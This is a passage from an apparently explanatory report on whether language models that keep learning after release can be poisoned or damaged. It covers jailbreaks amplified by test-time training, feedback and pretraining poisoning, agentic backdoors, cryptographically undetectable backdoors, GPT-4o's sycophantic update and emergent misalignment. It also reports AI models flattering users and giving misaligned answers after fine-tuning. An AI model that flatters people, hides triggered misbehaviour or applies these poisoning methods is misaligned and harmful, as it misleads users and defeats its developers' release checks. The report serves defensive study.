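The room is the distance from the stored value to the nearer limit. The function tanh always returns a value between −1 and 1, so training cannot push the weight past the limit. The trained numbers come from thin matrices like those in a LoRA adapter, and for the largest models they are stored in a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB. Deleting that file restores the released model exactly.

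The paper proves that rounding the updated weights gives back the released 4-bit codes. The proof is short because each weight's permitted range contains only values that round to its stored code. But it depends on conditions that are easy to break, one of which is that the rounding uses the original scales. Suppose the two largest weights in a block are 1.00 and 0.80, and training moves the larger one to 0.87, within its permitted range. If someone recomputes the block's scale from the new maximum, the 0.80 goes from 80% of the maximum to 92% and rounds to a different code, even though training did not change it.

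The weights also need storage precise enough to keep them inside very narrow ranges. In a model with 8 billion weights, storing the values at 16 bits put 37,443 weights outside their ranges after one update, while storing them at 32 bits put none outside. Freezing 272,192 weights, about 0.004% of the total, also fixed the problem. In two long runs on a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its range at the sixth update. Liu and colleagues found these errors because they compare every code after every update.

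None of this guarantees anything about the model's behaviour, because the check covers only the file. The paper acknowledges that a harmful update in this form does as much harm as any other harmful fine-tuning, though it is easier to withdraw. In one experiment, training went badly wrong before the researchers moved the weights back into their ranges. Every code was then correct, so the model passed the check, but its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was about two million. The unmodified 4-bit model scored about 29 on held-out passages.

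The limits also seem to have little effect on how much the model can learn. It recalled 58.9% of a set of new facts when training had to stay within the limits and 59.3% when it didn't, a difference well within the noise of three runs. This suggests that the limits wouldn't stop the model from learning false facts. Liu and colleagues note that an update could pass the check while carrying facts chosen to mislead. An operator who hashed only the released 4-bit file would see no change, so the separate file needs its own signature and safety tests.

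The other results are measurements. On published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, two families of open models, the method taught the models 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. After six updates to the 8-billion-weight model, recall of each earlier set of facts was at least 92.8% of its original level. This depended on mixing old material back in. In a smaller model updated without old material, recall of the first set fell to 19.3% of its original level after five more updates. The 8-billion-weight model also became worse at learning. In one run, recall of newly taught facts fell from 76% for the first set to 38% for the last.

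Each update uses up some of the room for later ones. In four sequences on a model with 1.7 billion weights, an update typically left 78% to 85% of the remaining room. At that rate, ten updates would leave between 8% and 20%, and a developer updating every five hours would reach that point in about two days. The operator can restore the room by rounding the updated weights into a new 4-bit file. This changed between 1% and 35% of the codes, depending on the training settings, and lowered scores on standard benchmarks by an average of 0.8 points. The new file is also a new release, so the tests of the old file don't apply to it.

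Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the work is preliminary. Of its 206 groups of experiments, 190 used a single random seed, and the paper lists eight claims from earlier drafts that they had to withdraw after later measurements. They taught the model facts and leave open whether the method can teach skills. They don't know whether the cycle of updating and re-rounding can continue indefinitely, and they haven't shown that an updated model can run as efficiently as the 4-bit original. They also chose all the training material themselves, so none of the experiments tests what would happen if hostile users supplied it.

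## Whether ordinary users can steer what a learning model becomes

Some intrusion detectors learn what normal web traffic looks like by averaging it. The detector turns each request into a point (a list of numbers) and tracks the mean of the points it has accepted. It accepts a new request if the point lies within a fixed distance of the mean, called the radius, and then includes that point in the mean. Suppose an attacker can only send requests and wants the detector to accept one that lies well outside the radius. The best strategy is to send requests that fall just inside the radius on the side nearest the target. Each one shifts the mean slightly toward the target, and the accepted region moves with it.

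If the detector never forgets a point, each new one counts for less as the total grows. The first attack point moves the mean by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the next by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the mean has moved this many radii:

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n)

A detector like this adapts more and more slowly to changes in legitimate traffic. Its designer can prevent this by giving every new point a fixed weight of 1/n, so that old points fade. Each attack point then moves the mean by 1/n of a radius, and i points move it by i/n radii. The table shows how many points the attacker needs when n is 1,000.

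| Distance to move the mean | Nothing forgotten | Old points fade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,400 | 5,000 |

The attack needs even fewer points when adaptation is faster. If n is 100, each new point has ten times the weight, and the attacker can move the mean three radii with 300 points.

Nelson and Joseph published the logarithmic result in 2006. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved it another way and added the linear result for detectors that forget. They also examined a detector that discards the old point most similar to the new one. In simulations with many dimensions, this detector was less secure than simple fading, although it had looked harder to attack. On real web requests and 20 classes of real exploits, the attack's progress against it was again roughly linear.

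### When honest users pull back

The figures in the table assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. If the attacker supplies only a share v of it, the honest points pull the mean back towards where it started. Once the mean has moved D radii, an average honest point pulls it back by D/n, while an attack point still pushes it forward by 1/n. The two forces balance when v = (1 − v)D, so the mean can't on average move further than:

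D = v / (1 − v)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by about a twentieth of a radius, however long the attack lasts. Moving it three radii requires controlling 75% of the traffic. The limit doesn't depend on n, so when honest traffic is present, faster adaptation lets the attacker reach the limit sooner but doesn't raise it.

This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points. If the mean moves far enough, the detector will start to reject some of them, and they will stop pulling the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that the detector reloads a safe version and stops learning for a while when false alarms exceed a set rate. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 1%, the attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by only 0.063 radii.

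These formulas don't apply directly to a language model, because it has billions of weights. But the same two conditions matter: how much of the relevant training data the attacker supplies, and whether any honest data counteract it.

### Tay

The best-known case of users corrupting a public chatbot is Microsoft's Tay. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

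Some of Tay's worst posts involved no learning, because users could tell it to repeat what they wrote. Tay produced other abusive replies without that command, and may have picked them up from earlier conversations. Microsoft's apology didn't explain how Tay learned. Tay may have updated its weights or reused saved text. Attackers have since poisoned saved text in other assistants. Tay is therefore poor evidence about what users can do to a model's weights, though it is good evidence that hostile users will organise within hours to corrupt a system that seems to learn from them.

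### Learning during a conversation

An attacker has the most influence over an adapter that learns from one session, because all the training data come from one person. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tested whether such an adapter makes a chatbot easier to jailbreak. After answering each message, their system takes one training step to make the message's text more predictable to the model. It doesn't train on the replies. The training changes only a LoRA adapter, which the system discards when the session ends.

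The researchers took 100 harmful behaviours from a standard jailbreak benchmark and wrote a 12-message conversation for each, with 11 messages leading up to a harmful request. They ran every conversation twice, once with the model training on the first 11 messages but not the request, and once with no training. They wrote all the messages in advance, so the model received the same ones both times, although its replies could differ. Another language model scored the final answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it met the request, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success.

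| Model | One answer, no updates | One answer, with updates | Best of ten, no updates | Best of ten, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Updates raised the attack success rate by an average of 13.00 percentage points when the model gave one answer and 22.25 points when the best of ten answers counted. The best-of-ten figure is relevant to any service that lets users regenerate an answer. Updates more than doubled the best-of-ten rate in the two models that had mostly resisted the same conversations.

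Feng and colleagues tested whether the content of the training text mattered by keeping the conversation the same and training the adapter on something else. The table gives the best-of-ten results.

| Training text | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no updates) | 67% | 69% | 20% | 19% |
| The attacker's messages | 85% | 85% | 51% | 43% |
| Harmless text on the same topic | 64% | 66% | 30% | 14% |
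| Harmful text on another topic | 72% | 74% | 26% | 21% |
| Harmless text on another topic | 67% | 58% | 21% | 28% |

Training on a replacement text changed the success rate by at most 11 points in either direction, which could be chance with only 100 behaviours. Gemma's 10-point gain, the smallest of the one-answer gains, could also be chance, but all four models moved in the same direction on both measures when they trained on the attacker's messages. The evidence is fairly strong that training text has to be both harmful and on the right topic to have much effect.

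Results from two other published attacks support this. Their earlier messages avoid explicit harmful requests, and updates did not consistently help either attack. For one of them, the effect of updates on the best-of-ten rate ranged from a 16-point fall to a 4-point rise.

The updates worked partly by changing the conversation. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers swapped the adapters and conversation histories of the two runs. When continuing the conversation from the run without updates, the model had a best-of-ten rate of 67% with its original weights and 71% with the updated adapter. The original model reached 80% when given the conversation from the run with updates. So the adapter seems to have had much of its effect earlier, through replies that made the final request easier to accept. The adapter also raised the rate from 5% to 35% when the model received the final request with no conversation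 before it.

That effect was narrow, so an attacker who wanted a generally less safe model would have gained very little from these updates. The adapted model complied 2.1% of the time, compared with 1% for the original, when asked for the other 99 harmful behaviours with no preceding conversation and counting one answer per request.

### Screening the text and checking the weights

The training text that made the attack work was also easy to detect. Feng and colleagues ran each incoming message through Qwen3Guard, a classifier that labels unsafe prompts, and ended the session at the first one it flagged. The classifier flagged all 100 attack conversations before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh message. By then the adapter had usually trained on several earlier messages, so a provider that let the session continue would need to discard the adapter as well as the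 flagged message.

The perfect score probably overstates how well screening would work. The researchers didn't try to get the conversations past this classifier, but a real attacker would. Attackers have defeated other fixed filters with simple disguises. A disguise might also weaken the poisoning, since the effect depended on what the text was about, but the study didn't test this. Its main results don't include the share of harmless conversations that the screen would block.

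A method that checked the weights did much worse. The detector, which Antonelli and colleagues had developed for other kinds of test-time training, uses a fixed list of 100 harmful requests with sample answers. It measures how much more predictable those answers become after an update:

score = average fall in perplexity / standard deviation of the falls

On Qwen3-8B, the detector flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. The adapter had mostly changed how the model responded to one request, while the detector looks for a consistent change across all 100 requests. The researchers also tried scoring each update separately and taking the highest score in the session. At the published threshold, this method flagged 80% of the attack sessions and 81% of 400 ordinary ones. When they raised the threshold to limit false alarms to 2%, it flagged no sessions.

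The system discarded the adapter after each session, so no other user was exposed to a changed model. Within a session, learning made an existing jailbreak more effective. The study tested only small models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, and one update rule. A larger model might learn more from 11 messages or resist them better.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Some test-time learning trains the model with rewards instead of training it to predict the user's text. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question many times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. This can make a model better at mathematics without an answer key, because on many questions the most common answer is right.

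In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on competition mathematics questions mixed with jailbreak prompts. The mixture had 60 jailbreak prompts for every 100 mathematics questions, so the attacker supplied 37.5% of the data. The table shows the results for one of three jailbreak collections. The last three columns give accuracy on the mathematics questions.

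| Model | Jailbreak success, before and after | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% |

Training on jailbreaks mostly made the models safer. Across the five models and three collections, the attack success rate fell in 13 of 15 cases, stayed the same in one, and rose in one, from 82% to 94%. Khattar and colleagues conclude that majority voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which is often to refuse.

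Refusals could also win the vote when they were a minority, because the software compares only the endings of the responses, and refusals tend to end with the same few phrases while harmful answers all end differently. This would explain why the smallest Qwen model, which at first complied with 74% of the prompts in one collection, complied with none of them after training. A different way of counting votes might remove this protection.

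The injected prompts made the models 1.5 to 14 percentage points less accurate at mathematics than clean training did in all 15 cases, even though the researchers trained for longer to make up for the diluted data. In eight cases the model ended up worse than before any training. Some models repeated stock phrases, and one often answered that a question was a classic problem whose answer was 0. If many users shared such a model, an attacker could make it less useful to all of them by sending requests that it refuses.

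Attackers can also make the models less safe. Khattar and colleagues wrote prompts that combine a harmful request with a mathematics question. They report that training on these prompts increased harmful answers, even in a model that was fairly resistant to the jailbreaks alone, and that simple filtering was not enough to fix the problem. In another test, they added 50 ordinary instruction-following requests, and the three models they report on became more willing to answer jailbreaks. This test involved no attacker, and its result fits the earlier evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

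### Poisoned thumbs-up feedback

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for users to poison a model that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems harder than poisoning one that learns from text users write. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the false one whenever it comes up. The model should make the false statement only some of the time, because rewarding one that it always makes has little effect.

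Their main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, and simulated the feedback. They mixed 200 poisoned ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones, trained the model on all of them, and asked it questions without the instruction to choose at random. One false claim was that an imaginary animal called a wag exists. The model picked that claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a release check that relied on such a test would have missed the attack.

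The attack was much weaker at making the model write false claims in its own answers than at making it prefer a false statement to a true one. With up to 2,000 poisoned ratings, the model's answers went back to what it had known before about both the imaginary animal and the financial news. With 5,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 10,000, the false claims appeared in 16% of its answers.

Insecure code was a worrying exception. After only 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of the programs the model wrote switched off the check that confirms a web server's identity. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already write such code, so the feedback only had to make it more common. A coding assistant that learns from its users would have the same weakness, since it can already write many kinds of insecure code.

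The number of poisoned ratings mattered far more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. In the intrusion detector, by contrast, an attacker with 1% of the traffic could move the mean by only a hundredth of a radius. The results differ because the detector's honest points pull directly against the attack, while the ordinary ratings in this experiment were largely unrelated to the false claim and so did little to counteract the poisoned ones. Hillel and colleagues propose much the same explanation.

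In a real service, honest users might also rate the same claim, and the attacker's share would then matter again, as it did in the earlier calculation for Cursor Tab.

The result also depends on the training method. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from answers rated individually as good or bad. With DPO, which learns from a user's preference between two answers, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. They call this comparable to the effect with KTO, but it looks much smaller. They also couldn't test the safeguards that commercial services may apply to feedback, such as limits on how much one account can contribute.

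### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The largest experiments on how much poisoned data an attacker needs concern pre-training, before a model has any users. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears.

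The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but needed no more poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

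Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to learning after deployment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The model still behaved normally without the trigger. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

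Clean data provide almost no training against a backdoor because the rare phrase that triggers it hardly ever appears in them. Ordinary ratings did little to correct the false news for the same reason. For a model with millions of users, 250 messages is a tiny number, and one person could send them in a day.

These experiments don't show that 250 messages can corrupt any learning chatbot. The model trained directly on text that the attacker had written, whereas a system that learns from ratings trains on its own outputs, which gives the attacker less control. A developer can also filter the messages, and gibberish is easy to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment didn't involve stealing data or reading a system's memory, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues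 leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned text.

A later experiment suggests that it does. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant a backdoor for AI agents in a model with 4 billion weights, using 100 billion tokens of training text. The researchers then trained the model in three more stages: on example answers, on preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts. The figure of 500,000 documents is calculated from the poisoning rate.

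| Poisoned documents | After pre-training | After example answers | After preferences | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 24.2 | 20.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Using ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed had almost no effect here. Even with about half a million documents, the trigger worked only about 4% of the time on a single attempt. Each run used one random seed. The runs also kept the amount of training text fixed, so they don't test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as models grow. But they do show that the figure of 250 documents, which was for triggering gibberish, can't be applied to triggering an agent's actions.

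### What later training does to a backdoor

A model that keeps learning might forget a backdoor, just as it forgets arithmetic. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, using a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. They had only three cases to compare and drew no conclusion about the cause.

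Forgetting would help a defender less in a live system, because the attacker can send more poison. If the backdoor fades slowly, occasional new messages might maintain it. Frequent updates could help the attacker too. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of those examples in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. If they are right, a system that takes many steps on small batches would let the attacker reach that number with fewer messages.

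Later training can also bring a backdoor out, as the table of agentic backdoors shows. After the model was pre-trained on about 500,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on 0.2% of prompts, so a test at that point would probably have found nothing. After the model trained on example answers, the trigger worked on 22.5%, and most of the effect survived two more stages. A plausible reason is that the model couldn't carry out the bad behavior until it had learned to act as an agent.

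Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether backdoors persist as inconclusive. In one study they cite, gibberish backdoors survived training on example answers and on preferences. In another, backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after pre-training. None of these experiments tested a backdoor over months of updates on live traffic, where honest users, new poisoned data and ordinary forgetting would all affect it at once.

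## Whether the effects of an update can be known before release

An update can damage a model even when every user is honest, because a training step that corrects one answer also changes others. In the two-weight model used earlier to explain certified regions, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose training adds 0.1 to each weight to raise the score of the input (1, 1). That score rises by 0.2, but the score of (1, 0.5) also rises by 0.15 and the score of (1, −2) falls by 0.1, although neither input was in the training data.

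A developer can measure these side effects for any list of inputs by running the model before and after the update, but nobody can list everything that users will type. In a deep network, the side effects also depend on the current weights. The same data can therefore affect two models differently, and training on the same examples in a different order can produce a different result. Even a perfect forecast of the model's answers wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release the model, because nobody has a complete specification of good behaviour to compare the answers with.

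### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had passed its checks. It withdrew the update within days, although nobody had attacked the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably added to the flattery, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

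OpenAI had tested the combined model as well as the separate changes. Results on its prepared tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged flattery, yet none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns.

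OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have exposed the model's flattery. The test partly measured the share of thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. People liked the model, and adding users would have given a more precise estimate of how much. As with the reward exploits in Cursor's Composer, people noticed the problem by watching the model in use, which took OpenAI about two days after the rollout finished. A model updated every five hours would have gone through nine or ten more versions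 by then, some of them trained on users' reactions to the flattering one.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to offer some versions to volunteers first, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to base rewards more on long-term user satisfaction. These measures should catch another flattering update but are less likely to catch a fault nobody has thought of. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests won't find everything.

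### How quickly safety training can disappear

Developers routinely test whether a model still refuses harmful requests, and fine-tuning can destroy that behaviour with very little data. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that ten examples could be enough. Zheng, Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), using Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with 7 billion weights. They trained it ten times on ten examples that recast the model as an "absolutely obedient agent". Its score on a standard safety test fell from 100% to zero.

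Further training on ten harmful requests, each paired with the original model's refusal, brought the score back up to about 99%. So the same twenty examples can leave the model safe or unsafe, depending on which ten come last.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the model still had what it learned in safety training but had stopped applying it, which they call spurious forgetting. They tested the idea on a small model trained from scratch on invented biographies. Once the model could answer questions about 100,000 imaginary people, they began teaching it facts about 20,000 more. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They then retrained it on half of the old questions, and it scored nearly 100% on the other half. It couldn't have learned those answers from the retraining, so it must have retained them.

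This kind of damage is easy to repair once found, but it is hard to find before release, because a perfect safety score is weak evidence of how the model will behave after training on ten more examples. Freezing the network's lowest layers reduced the damage. With six layers frozen, the obedience training raised the rate of successful jailbreaks to only 1.2%, compared with 99.8% when every layer could change. With three frozen, the rate was still about 80%. Zheng and colleagues say they don't offer this as a defence against jailbreaks.

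### Replaying safety examples

If updates make a model forget its safety training, methods designed to prevent forgetting might preserve that training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this in the setting of a fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads data and the provider trains the model on it. They first taught Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples. Then they fine-tuned it on school mathematics, on judging whether film reviews are positive, or on writing code. In the poisoned runs, 10% of the customer's examples were harmful requests with harmful answers.

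The most reliable method was Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before the update, the provider stores some safety prompts along with the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During the update, training minimises:

error on the customer's data + λ × average of (new scores − stored scores)²

The second term penalises the model for drifting from its old answers to the stored prompts, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The provider stored 250 safety examples for every 5,000 from the customer. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning, in per cent.

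| Method | Mathematics, clean | Mathematics, poisoned | Reviews, clean | Reviews, poisoned | Code, clean | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 6.2 | 78.3 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Clean mathematics problems did far more damage than clean film reviews, a difference that would have been hard to predict. A-GEM removes the part of each update that would raise the error on the stored safety examples. It worked well on clean data but much less well on poisoned data, which conflict directly with those examples. Learning without Forgetting stores no examples and penalises changes in the model's internal state. The paper reports the same attack success rates for it on clean and poisoned data in all three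 tasks, which looks odd and may be a copying error. When the share of harmful examples was raised to 20%, the attack success rate rose to 55.6% for Learning without Forgetting, compared with 3.5% for DER. At 30%, DER's rate was still only 4.8%.

DER had modest drawbacks. When trained on clean data, models scored 22.0% on the mathematics test with DER, compared with 24.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. After poisoned training, the DER models refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On poisoned mathematics data, DER cut the attack success rate from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B.

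These results are good evidence that ordinary updates don't have to destroy refusals. But the models had 2 to 7 billion weights and went through a single round of fine-tuning, while a live model would go through hundreds a year. The poison was also plain harmful text that nobody had designed to get past the replay. Replay protects only the behaviour in the stored examples, so storing refusals wouldn't have kept GPT-4o from flattering people.

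### Damage in unrelated subjects

Some side effects of an update appear on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans or offered plainly harmful advice. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

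The same code didn't produce the broad effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Someone reviewing only the code therefore couldn't have told which of the two datasets would produce it. A release check on refusals would probably have missed the problem too, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. In another version of the experiment, the misaligned answers appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger.

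Inspecting the data more closely may not be enough either. In a follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

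The effect seems to need concentrated data. In one study that Betley and colleagues describe, it appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code, and a small amount of further training on harmless examples reduced it. A shared model that learns from mixed traffic would therefore have some protection, but an adapter that learns from a single customer would have much less if that customer's work is full of insecure code.

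Later work suggests that the result is hard to predict from one model to the next. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, which gave 104 altered models. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using prompts from outside the subject of the training data, and measured the change in each as:

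shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 40% is a shift of 0.25, because it covers a quarter of the distance from 20% to 100%. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
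| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Model size didn't explain the differences. The two newest models, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, changed least, which is encouraging, but Qwen3.8 has an unusual design and the training applied to only part of it. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its apparent misalignment may be ordinary mistakes. Each combination was trained only once, and language models graded the results.

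A single overall score hid changes in individual behaviours. On the eight questions that most earlier studies used, the models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of zero, although their rate of discriminatory answers shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of altered models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues also cite 2026 work in which attempts to remove the misalignment only hid it. The resulting models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained a trigger.

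### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testers could have caught all the failures described so far by asking the right questions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors can't be found that way. The attacker in their proof is whoever trains the model, such as a company that a bank hires to build a classifier for loan applications. Their first method uses digital signatures:

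1. The attacker makes a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. The attacker builds a signature check into the network next to the honest classifier. The check treats a small part of each application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, as a possible signature on the rest.
3. If the signature is invalid, the network gives the honest answer.
4. If it is valid, the network gives whatever answer the attacker chose.

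With the toy keys from earlier (n = 33 and e = 3), an application whose hash is 5 sets off the backdoor only if the signature is 14. A tester has a 1 in 33 chance of guessing it at random. With real keys of more than 600 digits, the chance is around 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. A cleverer search won't help, because anyone who found a triggering input would have forged a signature. The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

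Someone who inspected the weights might notice that the network contains a signature check. The second method hides even that, but it works only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. In the main example, the first layer's weights are random and training sets only the last layer. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random offset. The attacker draws g from a rigged source, so that for a secret key k the product g·k is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For instance, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. The last layer adds up the hidden units, so the total changes sign too and the decision flips. To tell the rigged weights from honest ones, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices (regular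 grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard for any practical computer. Having all the weights and the training data makes no difference.

An ordinary user of a learning model can use neither method, because the first requires control of the network itself and the second requires control of the random numbers used to train it. A user can only contribute data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that an attack through poisoned data would probably leave traces. The result matters more to a developer who starts from somebody else's model. They show that the signature backdoor can be built to survive later gradient steps, and therefore every update.

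*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general reason why poisoned data are a weaker tool. If an attacker uses labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training process and learn the rule too. An attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

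Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using inputs of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one of the 16 positions, the planted trigger was 86% to 94% accurate and the defender's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both did no better than chance.

The defender in this argument already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, but a developer usually has none before a release. Kaneko also tried to find such inputs by searching the poisoned model, which worked for the simpler rules. But the search was given the attacker's chosen output, which a real developer wouldn't know. The argument also excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. The argument is more useful for cleaning up after a discovered attack than for deciding whether an update is safe to release.

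### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Even without hidden triggers, ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs enough clean tests that a model failing at that rate would have at most a 0.1% chance of passing them all:

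0.99999ⁿ ≤ 0.001

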